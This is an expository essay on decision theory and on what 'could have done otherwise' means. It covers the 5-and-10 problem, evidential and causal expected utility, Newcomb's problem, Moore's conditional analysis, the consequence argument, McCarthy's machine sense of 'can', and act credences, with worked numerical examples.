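# "Could have done otherwise" in decision-making, and predictions of one's own choice that fulfil themselves

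## Weighing several options when only one will be taken

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose. On the usual account, the agent lists the acts open to it, works out what would follow from each, and takes the one with the best results. But the agent will take only one of these acts, so most of what it works out concerns events that never happen. Its choice is also an event like any other, so the agent can have beliefs about it beforehand, sometimes well-founded ones. Philosophers of free will, decision theorists, game theorists and logicians have all had to ask how comparing the acts can make sense under these conditions, and how an agent's belief about its own choice can spoil the comparison.

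In the standard toy case, a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill lie on a table, you may take only one, and you care only about money. You should obviously take the ten. But *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, contains an argument for taking the five that runs roughly like this: I always take the larger sum; suppose I take the five; then the five must be the larger sum; so I should take it.

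This argument persuades nobody, and its third step is the one that feels wrong, because a bill's value does not depend on whether I pick it up. But the same inference is sound in other cases. If you watch a shrewd stranger choose between two bills that you can't read, her choice is decent evidence about which is larger. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learn that a rational agent took the $1, you should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. Yet if she had taken the $1 in the ordinary situation, with no such buyer, she would have been poorer for it.

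A post on the same forum, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, objects that an agent shouldn't infer an option's value from having chosen it. That sounds right, but it doesn't quite explain what goes wrong. The agent believes that it takes the larger sum and that the ten is larger, and now supposes that it takes the five. It has to give up one of those two beliefs, and it isn't obvious what rule would make it give up the one about its habits and keep the one about the bills.

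*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the difficulty to the agent's place in the world. One of its characters, Alexei, plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that lead to the best pictures. Another, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and her choice is one more fact about that environment. Since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. The paper also describes a program that takes $5 instead of $10 because of a valid formal proof, so careful logic alone doesn't remove the problem.

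### The basic terms

An *option* is an act the agent can decide on now and compares with others, such as taking the ten. The agent's *menu* is the set of its options. An *outcome* is a result the agent cares about, such as being ten dollars richer, and its *utility* is a number for how much the agent values it. For convenience, one dollar counts as one unit of utility.

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, such as a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads. The *conditional probability* of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the credence in X supposing that Y is true. It equals P(X & Y) divided by P(Y), a ratio that is undefined when P(Y) is zero. For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their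 probabilities. If each dollar has a utility of 1, a ticket that pays ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected utility of 5.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if something were the case, whether or not it is, such as "if I took the five, I would have five dollars". Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, treat such claims as central to rational choice. In their account, a person facing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if she performed it.

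*Determinism* is the thesis that, given how things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. A wound-up clockwork toy is a familiar illustration, since its springs and gears let it run only one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from predictability and fatalism, which people often confuse with it. A chaotic system may follow deterministic laws and still be impossible for anyone in the same world to predict, while parts of an indeterministic world may be easy to predict. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas a determinist can think that a student passes because she studied.

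### Two ways of scoring an option

That student is a stock example, and she starts out with a bad argument. Either I will pass or I won't, she reasons, and in both cases I'd have had more fun not studying. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supplies numbers. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she had fun instead; failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she had fun. Not studying wins in both cases. Her mistake is that studying changes how likely the two cases are. If her credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't, the expected utilities are

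studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

and she should open her books. So the weights have to vary with the option. Decision theorists disagree about *how* they should vary.

*Evidential decision theory* is the view that the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities. The score of an act A is its *conditional expectation*, the average outcome the agent expects on the supposition, treated as information, that it takes A:

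V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and u(O) is the utility of each. V(A) measures how welcome the news would be that one had done A. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement. One attraction, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, is that the formula does not mention causes, and causation is notoriously hard to define. However, V(A) is undefined when the agent gives A a credence of zero. Demski and Garrabrant show that the calculation becomes 0/0 for an agent that knows it will do something else. In their statement of evidential decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that the agent does not consider such acts.

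*Causal decision theory* is the view that the agent should rank options by what they would bring about, holding fixed everything outside its influence. The motive is that evidence and influence can come apart. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and see heads, you have evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss does nothing to the second. David Lewis's version of the formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, is

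U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A & K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on its actions. The weight on K is the same for every option.

This doesn't repeat the student's original mistake, because the hypotheses already include the effect of studying on passing. Suppose she has credence 0.7 that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't, 0.2 that she would pass either way, and 0.1 that she would fail either way. Studying then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.7 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. The two formulas agree here, giving the same scores as the evidential calculation, because the only link between studying and passing is that studying helps.

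Causal decision theorists have several formulas. Gibbard and Harper's weights each outcome O by the agent's credence in the counterfactual that O would result if the agent did A. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives a case where this formula fails. Someone offers you, for $100, a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. Suppose, though, that there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, so both get credence zero and the bet scores zero, the same as declining it. Lewis avoids this by letting his hypotheses specify the *chances* each act would give to the outcomes. Where there is always a fact about what would result from each act, and the outcomes cover everything the agent values, the two formulas give the same scores.

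The evidential and causal scores use different kinds of supposition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with an example from outside decision theory. If Nazi Germany *did* have nuclear weapons in 1944, then something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped Hitler from using them, since we know that he didn't. If Germany *had had* them, he probably would have used them. In the first sentence we add a supposition to everything we know and resolve the conflicts. In the second we imagine history running as it did up to a point and then changing. The faulty argument about the bills uses the first kind of supposition, which is partly why it seems convincing.

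### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a case in which the two scores differ, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would one-box. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this.

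| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

We calculate the evidential score first, assuming the prediction is 99% accurate whichever way she chooses. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes.

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

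V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing wins by a mile. The predictor doesn't even need to be impressive, since with these sums any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

To calculate the causal score, we hold fixed the hypotheses K, which here are "full" and "empty". The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does will change what is in the box. Her credence that the box is full is *q*.

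U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

In the causal calculation, the expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever q is. This calculation uses the same credence in the million for both acts because neither affects what the predictor did, whereas the evidential calculation uses a different credence for each because each act is a sign of what the predictor did.

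Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it. One-boxers point to the record: people who took one box nearly always left with a million, and people who took both nearly always left with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the million was either there or not before anyone chose. A friend who could see inside the opaque box and wanted you to get as much money as possible would tell you to take both boxes, whether it was full or empty. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes, travellers in business class are also richer than those in economy, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. The same book describes an awkward case for the evidential side, in which someone threatens to reveal the contents before the choice unless the agent pays £100,000. On the evidential view she should pay, because she would rate taking both boxes higher whatever she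 saw inside, and so she now expects that she would find the box empty.

Two-boxers usually explain the record by saying that the set-up rewards irrational people. They can even concede that it would be wise to become a one-boxer before the predictor looks, while insisting that two-boxing is still right once the boxes are on the table. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this excuse. They argue that the predictor responds only to which act the agent will take, not to how she reasons, so to get the million she only has to be predictably someone who takes one box. They defend a third theory, with a different account of what to hold fixed.

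The same structure can arise without a superhuman predictor. Suppose two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, one year each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Whatever the partner does, confessing shortens one's own sentence. Suppose also that each is 80% confident that the other, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. Her expected sentence is then 4 years given that she confesses and 2.4 years given that she stays silent. Evidential decision theorists recommend silence, while causal decision theorists recommend confession.

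### What the formulas leave open

Both formulas take the list of options as given. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature allow only one act, so including any others on the list needs an argument. Determinism is a particular worry for causal theorists. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes judging an option by how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes it and every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. But if those facts settle what the agent does, no such world exists for any option the agent won't take. An account of options has to explain in what sense the agent could have done otherwise.

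It is also unclear whether an option needs a probability. An agent's *act credence* is its credence that it will take a given option in the choice it is now making. The evidential formula requires an act credence above zero. Lewis's causal formula does not obviously use act credences, at least when an act and a hypothesis K together settle everything the agent cares about. Some philosophers hold that an agent cannot rationally have act credences while it is still deliberating.

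Act credences can still affect the scores indirectly, though. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's value for q depends on what she thinks the predictor did, which depends on what she thinks she will do. If she is sure that she will one-box, q is 0.99 and her causal scores are $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for two. If she is sure that she will two-box, q is 0.01 and the scores fall to $10,000 and $11,000. The ranking stays the same here because the gap is always $1,000, but in other problems the ranking changes as well.

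A prediction can also prevent the agent from comparing its options. Suppose the agent at the table with the two bills becomes certain, for whatever reason, that it will take the five. The evidential formula then gives the ten no score. If the agent considers only acts that have scores, it will take the five, which makes its prediction correct.

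## What "could have done otherwise" means

Suppose the agent at the table takes the ten-dollar bill. Most of us would say it could have taken the five. It couldn't have taken a twenty, because there was no twenty on the table. The agent took neither, so what actually happened doesn't explain why we judge the two cases differently.

### The conditional analysis

G. E. Moore drew the same contrast in *Ethics* (1912) with two things he did not do one morning. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes, but he could not have run two miles in five. He suggested that some acts depend on our wills, in the sense that we would have acted differently if we had chosen differently. Philosophers call the resulting definition the *conditional analysis*: a person could have done A if and only if she would have done A had she chosen to.

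Determinism is compatible with this kind of ability. Even if the past and the laws of nature fixed Moore's choice to stay at home, it may still be true that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to. However, two well-known cases raise problems for the definition.

J. L. Austin's lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956) describes a golfer who misses a very short putt and is furious with himself because he thinks he could have holed it in exactly those conditions. He chose to hole it and tried. So it's false that he would have holed it if he had chosen to, and the conditional analysis implies that he couldn't have. Decision theorists can accommodate this example by saying that the golfer's option was to make a certain stroke, and that the ball going in was one possible outcome, with some probability.

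Keith Lehrer's example in *Cans Without Ifs* (1968) is harder for the analysis to handle. Someone offers a man a bowl of red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he can't bring himself to choose one. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so he would have taken a sweet if he had chosen to. The analysis therefore implies that he could have taken one, but it seems that he couldn't.

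Adding that he must also have been *able* to choose the sweet doesn't repair the definition, because we then need to explain that ability. If we apply the same analysis again, we get only that he would have chosen the sweet if he had chosen to choose it, which doesn't help. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, reported that philosophers generally conceded that Moore's definition fails, though they disagreed about how much this matters for free will.

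Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, questions Lehrer's description of the case, suggesting that a phobia, like any other fear, makes an act extremely unattractive but leaves it available. On this view, a person who is terrified of spiders can decide to touch one but doesn't want to. We could test this by asking whether the man with the sweets would take one to save his child's life. If he would, it seems that he could have taken one all along. Lehrer could reply that his man wouldn't take one for any reason. If there are such people, the conditional analysis is wrong about them.

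### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) contains the best-known argument that determinism rules out ability to do otherwise. It is called the *consequence argument*, and it has three premises:

1. Nothing that anyone can do now would make a difference to the distant past.
2. Nothing that anyone can do would make a difference to the laws of nature.
3. The distant past and the laws together fix everything that anyone does. (This is determinism.)

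Van Inwagen concludes that nobody can do anything except what they actually do. He relies on the rule of inference that if I have no say over some facts, and no say over whether they guarantee a result, then I have no say over the result.

*Compatibilists*, who think that free will and determinism can both be real, usually reply that "can" is ambiguous. Suppose I take the ten. I can grant that no choice of mine would cause a change in the distant past or in the laws. It doesn't follow that I would have failed to take the five if I had chosen it. If I had chosen it, then something in the past or the laws would have been different, but my choice wouldn't have *made* it different. (Whether to imagine a different past or a small miracle is a further problem, which David Lewis took up.)

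This reply has some merit, but it relies on the conditional sense of "can", which Lehrer's example puts in doubt. Schwarz adds that settling the debate about freedom wouldn't be enough, because the puzzle also concerns whether an agent has more than one option at all. Randomness in the world wouldn't obviously help either, because when we ask what somebody should do, we aren't asking how a chance process inside her should turn out. Decision theory needs a sense of "can" that applies to an ordinary machine running an ordinary program.

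### "Can" for machines

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed a sense of "could have done otherwise" in 1969, and McCarthy (2000) revised it. They treat the world as a set of deterministic machines that send signals to one another. To find out what one machine can do, we replace its outgoing signals with arbitrary ones of our own. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would lead to it, even if the machine would never send that sequence.

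McCarthy gives an example with three machines. Machine 2 is in effect a counter, which starts at 0 and never goes down. Machine 1's first signal is a 2, so the counter jumps straight to 2 and is never at 1. But if we cut machine 1's wire and send a 1 instead, the counter goes to 1. So machine 1 can put the counter at 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't put it at 1, because its signals only add to the counter, and machine 1 is already moving it to 2. The whole system is deterministic, but there is still a clear difference between what machine 1 doesn't do and what machine 3 can't do.

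McCarthy thinks that young children and fairly simple programs can represent "I can, but I won't" about themselves. He also thinks this notion is roughly right for a robot that decides by reasoning. While reasoning, the robot hasn't yet worked out what it will do, so it is appropriate to consider anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

On this definition, what a machine can do depends on its place in the system, not on what it is like inside. This gives some strange answers for people, depending on where we draw the line between the machine and the rest of the system. If we draw it at a man's joints and replace their movements with arbitrary ones, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would get him over. If we draw it at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, because his muscles are too weak, but he can ride a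 unicycle without ever having learned. If we draw it further back, at an imaginary "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it.

The same applies to the man with the red sweets. He can't take a sweet if his aversion blocks the signal from his decision to his hand, but he can if it only affects which decision he makes. McCarthy doesn't think any one cut is correct. We could keep making narrower cuts until people can do only what they actually do, but he points out that such a narrow notion of "can" would be superfluous.

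### "Could" as a label in a search

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, reaches a similar view by looking at how planning programs search. One simple kind of planner starts from the present state and builds a collection of states marked as reachable. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable. It has to mark its basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise the search could not begin. Yudkowsky suggests that when we feel we could do something, we are experiencing this label in our own planning.

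Anna Salamon calls systems like this "could/would/should" agents. They list the actions they could take, estimate what would happen if they took each one, and take the one they should, meaning the one with the highest expected payoff.

Consider a deterministic route planner in a delivery van. The van is at a junction, and three roads lead to the depot:

| Road | First leg | Second leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
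| Bridge road | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Valley road | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Hill road | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

The planner first marks all three turnings as reachable. It follows each road to the end of its first leg, marks that place as reachable, and continues until it reaches the depot. Then it adds up the times for each route, compares the totals of 20, 35 and 50, and sends the van over the bridge.

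Given the program and the map, the planner was always going to pick the bridge road. But it had to compare the totals for all three routes to determine that 20 minutes was the shortest. If a flood raises the second leg of the bridge road from 8 minutes to 40, that route takes 52 minutes, and the same program picks the valley road. The valley road was also an option on the dry day, in the sense that the van would have taken it if the planner's output had been "valley". Moore and McCarthy would therefore agree that the van could have gone that way.

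Yudkowsky applies the same idea to a man standing near a cliff. The man could jump, because jumping is one of his basic actions. It may also be physically impossible that he *will* jump, because, given his brain, he will never choose to. Yudkowsky thinks both statements are true, and that people get confused about determinism because they take the second to contradict the first.

A commenter under *Possibility and Could-ness* objected that this "could" is only a product of our ignorance. Someone who knows no astronomy might think that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning celestial mechanics, he might say that Mars could still be anywhere if it wanted to be. But that only means that Mars would be somewhere else if Mars were different, which the commenter thought was uninformative.

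This objection seems hasty, because Mars doesn't compare orbits, whereas the van's route depends on a comparison between three roads. We can't explain how the planner picked one road without mentioning that it examined the other two. So calling the roads "reachable" helps explain the van's route in a way that saying Mars "could be anywhere" doesn't help explain its orbit.

The commenter has a point, because the label describes how a search runs, and a search can be wrong about what the agent is able to do. If a landslide blocked the hill road last night and nobody has updated the map, the planner marks the road as reachable when it isn't. The planner also never considers a newly opened tunnel that isn't on the map, even though the van could go through it. So we have to distinguish what an agent treats as an option from what it is really able to do.

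### What a deliberating agent has to believe

People who believe in determinism still have to decide what to have for lunch. Van Inwagen and several other philosophers think that this involves them in a contradiction, since a person who is deliberating must assume that nothing has yet determined her choice. Kapitan denies this. He imagines a hiker who stops at a fork and says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that as far as he can tell nothing is going to make him choose one or the other. Kapitan takes "as far as I can tell" seriously, and suggests that an agent regards an act as open when she presumes two things:

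- She would do it if she chose to, and wouldn't do it otherwise.
- Her beliefs don't settle whether she will do it.

The second condition is a kind of *epistemic* openness, because it concerns the agent's information, not the state of the universe. A determinist can easily meet it. She believes that something has already settled which path she will take, but she has no belief about which one. So she doesn't believe of either path that she is bound to take it or bound not to.

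Kapitan tests this with the example of Nadia, who is choosing between 32 flavours of ice cream. An astrologer has convinced her that the stars have already determined that she won't choose one particular flavour, but she doesn't know which. If deliberation required her to think of every flavour as undetermined, she couldn't sensibly deliberate and would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable. Nadia is hungry, she has likes and dislikes, and she will get whatever she orders, so she has good reason to think about which flavour to have. That seems right, although Kapitan allows that his opponents may have different intuitions.

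The first condition matters too. Van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors who believes that exactly one is locked but doesn't know which. The man can deliberate about which door to try, but not about which door to leave by, because he doesn't believe of either door that he would leave by it if he chose to.

The second condition needs refining because people forget things. Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By 2.44 he has forgotten this, and he starts wondering whether to play golf at three. He still has a stored belief that he will be bowling then, which rules out golf. But he is plainly deliberating, so Kapitan makes openness depend on what the agent *takes* himself to believe at the time.

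All of this concerns what an agent presumes. The hiker may presume that he can take the left path even though a bear is blocking it. Kapitan's conditions explain how a determinist can deliberate without contradicting herself, but they don't guarantee that she can perform the acts she deliberates about.

### Which acts belong on the menu

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks what should count as an option for an agent with imperfect information. He starts from a sense of "can" that is close to Moore's but avoids defining ability by what would happen if the agent chose the act. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will go down whatever they believe or want, but which way a walker turns at a junction depends on their beliefs and desires. So he says, roughly, that an agent can do something if some decision would bring it about and the agent would make that decision given suitably different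 beliefs and desires. He leaves it open whether wanting to touch a spider is a suitable difference for someone with a severe phobia.

He then proposes that the menu should include only things the agent can do, and that everything the agent can do should have an option on the menu that would lead to it. The blocked hill road breaks the first rule and the missing tunnel breaks the second. Schwarz's own example is a walker who can only turn left or right. If we added "lift off into the sky" to her menu, that option might have the highest expected utility, and flying would then be the right choice according to decision theory.

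It also matters how the agent describes its options. Suppose you come across a bush with berries that are probably blueberries but might be poisonous tutsan berries. Say that your credence in blueberries is 0.9, that eating a blueberry is worth 1, that eating a tutsan berry is worth −100, and that walking on is worth 0. Then the expected utilities are

eating a berry from this bush: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1

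eating a blueberry from this bush: 1

and you should walk on. But if the berries are in fact blueberries, then eating one *is* eating a blueberry, and you can do it. If we put the act on your menu under that description, it comes out best, because the description has quietly ruled out the poison. So an option shouldn't contain information that the agent doesn't have.

This requirement is hard to meet. Even "raise my arms" contains information I might lack, because my muscles might have just stopped working. Retreating to "try to raise my arms" leads to another problem, which Schwarz illustrates with an example from Richard Jeffrey. An experienced marksman adjusting his aim to the wind can hold the rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. He controls which one he uses, but he has no words for them, and there aren't thousands of different tryings he could tell apart.

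Schwarz's solution is easiest to see in a robot whose basic commands are just tags in its memory, such as X and Y. The robot has a credence of, say, 0.8 that it will move left if it selects X, and 0.2 that it will stay where it is, so X does not itself mean "move left". If the robot learns that the floor is slippery, these credences might change to 0.5 each, but X is still available. Schwarz argues that such a robot can assume that all its commands are available and be uncertain only about their results. He thinks that evolution has probably built us in roughly the same way. The robot's basic commands play the same role as the basic actions that Yudkowsky's planner marks as reachable at the start.

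This doesn't cover one kind of case. Suppose a demon is watching your brain and will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. Then you can't even decide to turn left, but because you don't know about the demon, turning left is still on your menu. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only to agents with full control over their decisions. This restricts the theory's scope, though probably not in a way that matters for most everyday decisions.

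### Equal availability

An agent's options are *equally available* if the set it chooses from includes all of them before it evaluates any, and the agent doesn't remove an option because it expects not to choose it.

An agent may still remove an act from its options because it can't perform it, so the planner should delete the hill road when it learns of the landslide. An expectation about the agent's own choice is a different sort of reason. Schwarz describes Jack, who can get to town by bus for £2 or by chauffeured limousine for £2,000. We all know he'll take the bus. But he takes it because the limousine is a waste of money, and that couldn't be his reason if the limousine weren't one of his options. So options can be equally available even when the agent is far more likely to take one than another.

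This definition differs from Kapitan's account in one respect. Nadia rules out chocolate before she considers her 32 flavours. It gives her a rash, she may not even like it, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Kapitan says that she therefore no longer regards chocolate as open, even though she knows that she would eat it if she chose to. That may well describe Nadia accurately, but while the rash is a reason to give chocolate a low score, her belief that she won't choose it gives her no further reason to. If options are to be equally available, chocolate has to remain an option, and Nadia rejects it because of its low score.

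It makes no difference for Nadia, because she has already considered chocolate and judged it soundly, but it can make a difference for the van. Suppose a programmer sees in the logs that the planner always picks the bridge road, and deletes the other two roads to save time. On a dry day the van still reaches the depot in 20 minutes. On the day of the flood it takes the bridge road and arrives in 52 minutes, when the valley road would have taken 35.

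## Why being an option is different from having a probability

The programmer deleted two of the van's roads because the planner never picked them. A more cautious programmer might keep all three and give each a probability, say 0.98 for the bridge road and 0.01 for each of the others. But the planner compares totals of 20, 35 and 50 minutes, and it doesn't need the probabilities to calculate them. Decision theorists have two standard ways of describing an act, and only one gives the act a probability.

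### Acts as functions and acts as propositions

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), described a decision with a table. Each column is a *state*, a way the world might be that doesn't depend on what the agent does. Each row is an act, and Savage treated the act as nothing more than the outcomes in its row. In mathematical terms, it is a function from states to outcomes. Suppose the ten-dollar bill might be a worthless counterfeit, and your credence that it is genuine is 0.8:

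| | Ten is genuine (0.8) | Ten is counterfeit (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ten | $10 | $0 |
| Take the five | $5 | $5 |

Taking the ten scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and taking the five scores 5. The 0.8 and 0.2 are probabilities of the columns, which represent whether the ten is genuine. You could take either bill in either case, so no column or combination of columns amounts to "I take the ten", and the table can't include a probability that you take it.

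This works only if the states are independent of the acts, and in the student's case "pass" and "fail" were not. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) states Savage's rule in a way that also covers cases like hers. The rule requires a probability distribution over results for each act but doesn't specify where to get it. Evidential and causal decision theory are two ways of supplying it.

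In Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, an act is a proposition. "I take the ten" is true or false, like "the ten is genuine", and the agent has a credence in both. Jeffrey thought this was simpler because he no longer needed separate categories for acts, states and outcomes. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Isaac Levi argued that this misread Savage, who could also treat all three as propositions and was only restricting which of them get probabilities in a given decision. The same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another. If a friend is betting on which bill you take, "you take the ten" is a state in her decision table, and she needs a probability for it.

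### What happens when the act credences change

We can use Jeffrey's approach to check whether act credences matter to the comparison. Suppose you are 90% confident that you will take the ten, and then something changes your mind and you are 90% confident that you will take the five. Your opinion of the bills stays the same. These are your credences in the four possible combinations:

| | 0.9 for the ten, 0.1 for the five | 0.1 for the ten, 0.9 for the five |
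|---|---|---|
| You take the ten, and it is genuine | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| You take the ten, and it is counterfeit | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| You take the five, and the ten is genuine | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| You take the five, and the ten is counterfeit | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Every number in the table has changed. But to score the ten, we divide the first two rows by your credence that you take it:

before: (0.72 / 0.9) × 10 + (0.18 / 0.9) × 0 = 8

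after: (0.08 / 0.1) × 10 + (0.02 / 0.1) × 0 = 8

Taking the five has an expected value of 5 both times. When your credence in an act falls to a ninth of what it was, your credence in the act together with each of its outcomes falls by the same factor, so your credence in each outcome given the act stays the same. You should therefore prefer the ten even when you are fairly sure you will take the five.

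This calculation uses the evidential score and assumes that the conditional probabilities don't change. Causal scores can shift with the act credences, as they did in Newcomb's problem, and in some cases the ranking reverses.

### Credence zero

Suppose your credence that you will take the ten keeps falling. At 0.01, the probability that the ten is genuine given that you take it is 0.008 / 0.01, or 0.8. At one in a million, it is 0.0000008 / 0.000001, still 0.8. At zero, it is 0/0, the division by zero that Demski and Garrabrant describe.

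So the score stays at 8 as you become more certain that you won't take the ten, but once P(ten) is zero, your other credences no longer determine the score. The rule connecting the two kinds of probability is P(genuine | ten) × P(ten) = P(genuine & ten), and when P(ten) is zero, any value of P(genuine | ten) satisfies it. The bill hasn't changed, and it still scores 8 in Savage's table.

One remedy is to require the agent's model of the world to give every action a nonzero probability. Everitt and colleagues do this because the agent couldn't deliberate about an action with zero probability. They admit that this makes the model slightly wrong, since their agent follows a deterministic policy, so one action is certain. Very small probabilities can also lead to absurd expectations if the agent has poor beliefs about what would happen in those unlikely cases.

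Another remedy is to stop treating conditional probabilities as ratios. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have a probability for each outcome given each act, but none for the acts themselves. He allows such gaps as long as the agent could in principle fill them in consistently. If we also want to allow probabilities conditional on acts with probability zero, he suggests requiring the ratio rule only where the act's probability is above zero.

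This seems like the better remedy, because your reason for thinking the ten is probably genuine concerns the bill, and you still have that reason when you become certain that you will take the five. But it requires rebuilding Jeffrey's theory, which in its original form implies that agents have probabilities for their options. Rabinowicz says the theory's conditions on preferences would have to be much weaker.

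### The best option and the expected result

Act credences do have a use, which is to forecast how a choice will turn out. Suppose that both bills are certainly genuine again and that you are 90% confident that you will take the ten. The best option is worth $10. The expected result of facing the choice is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = $9.50

Suppose you can take either a $10 bill or a $5 bill. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of the proposition that you take one or the other is the average of the two amounts, weighted by your credence that you will take each. If your credence is 0.1 for the $10 bill and 0.9 for the $5 bill, the proposition is worth $5.50, but your best option is still worth $10.

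Which value you should use depends on what you are choosing. Suppose someone at the door offers you $9.75 to stay out of the room with the bills. If you grab the wrong bill one time in ten, and can't do anything about it now, you should accept, because going in is worth only $9.50 on average. But if the $9.75 and both bills are in front of you and you can take any one of them, you should take the ten. It would be a mistake to turn down the bills on the grounds that you get only $9.50 on average when you pick one.

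Even philosophers who reject act credences can accept that you can predict, at the door, which bill you will take. Rabinowicz quotes Levi as allowing that an agent at the first stage of a sequence of choices may well have probabilities for what it will choose at the second. At the door, taking a particular bill isn't yet one of your options, so you can predict your choice just as you would predict somebody else's.

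### Equal availability is not equal probability

It might seem that an agent who treats its options as equally available should give them equal credence. For the two bills, that would be 1/2 each. But suppose we notice that you could pick up the five with your left hand or your right. If you don't care which hand you use, this changes nothing of importance. But there are now three options, and equal credences would be 1/3 each:

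| | Credence with two options | Credence with three options | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ten | 1/2 | 1/3 | $10 |
| Take the five | 1/2 | 2/3 (1/3 for each hand) | $5 |

The forecast falls from $7.50 to about $6.67 only because we described the options in more detail. If we had instead counted taking the ten with the left hand and taking it with the right hand as separate options, the forecast would have risen to about $8.33. Taking the ten is the best option under each description. In Savage's theory, there is no third option, because two acts with the same outcome in every state count as the same act.

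So options can be equally available whatever credences the agent has about choosing them, as with Jack and his limousine. Any credences above zero avoid division by zero, and equal ones do so no better than unequal ones.

### Being undecided and tossing a coin

A credence of 1/2 is also different from a plan to toss a coin. If you are completely undecided between the bills, you still have two options, worth $10 and $5. If you also have a coin, you have a third option: toss it, and take the ten on heads and the five on tails. That option is worth $7.50 on average. You can have a high or low credence that you will toss the coin, as with any other option.

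This matters more in games. In *matching pennies*, two players each put down a coin with heads or tails showing. You win $1 from your opponent if the coins differ and lose $1 if they match. Suppose your opponent can tell what you have decided but can't predict a coin toss. You lose whether you decide on heads or tails. Having been evenly split a minute ago doesn't help, because your opponent waits until you have decided. But if you let a toss settle which side you show, you will break even on average.

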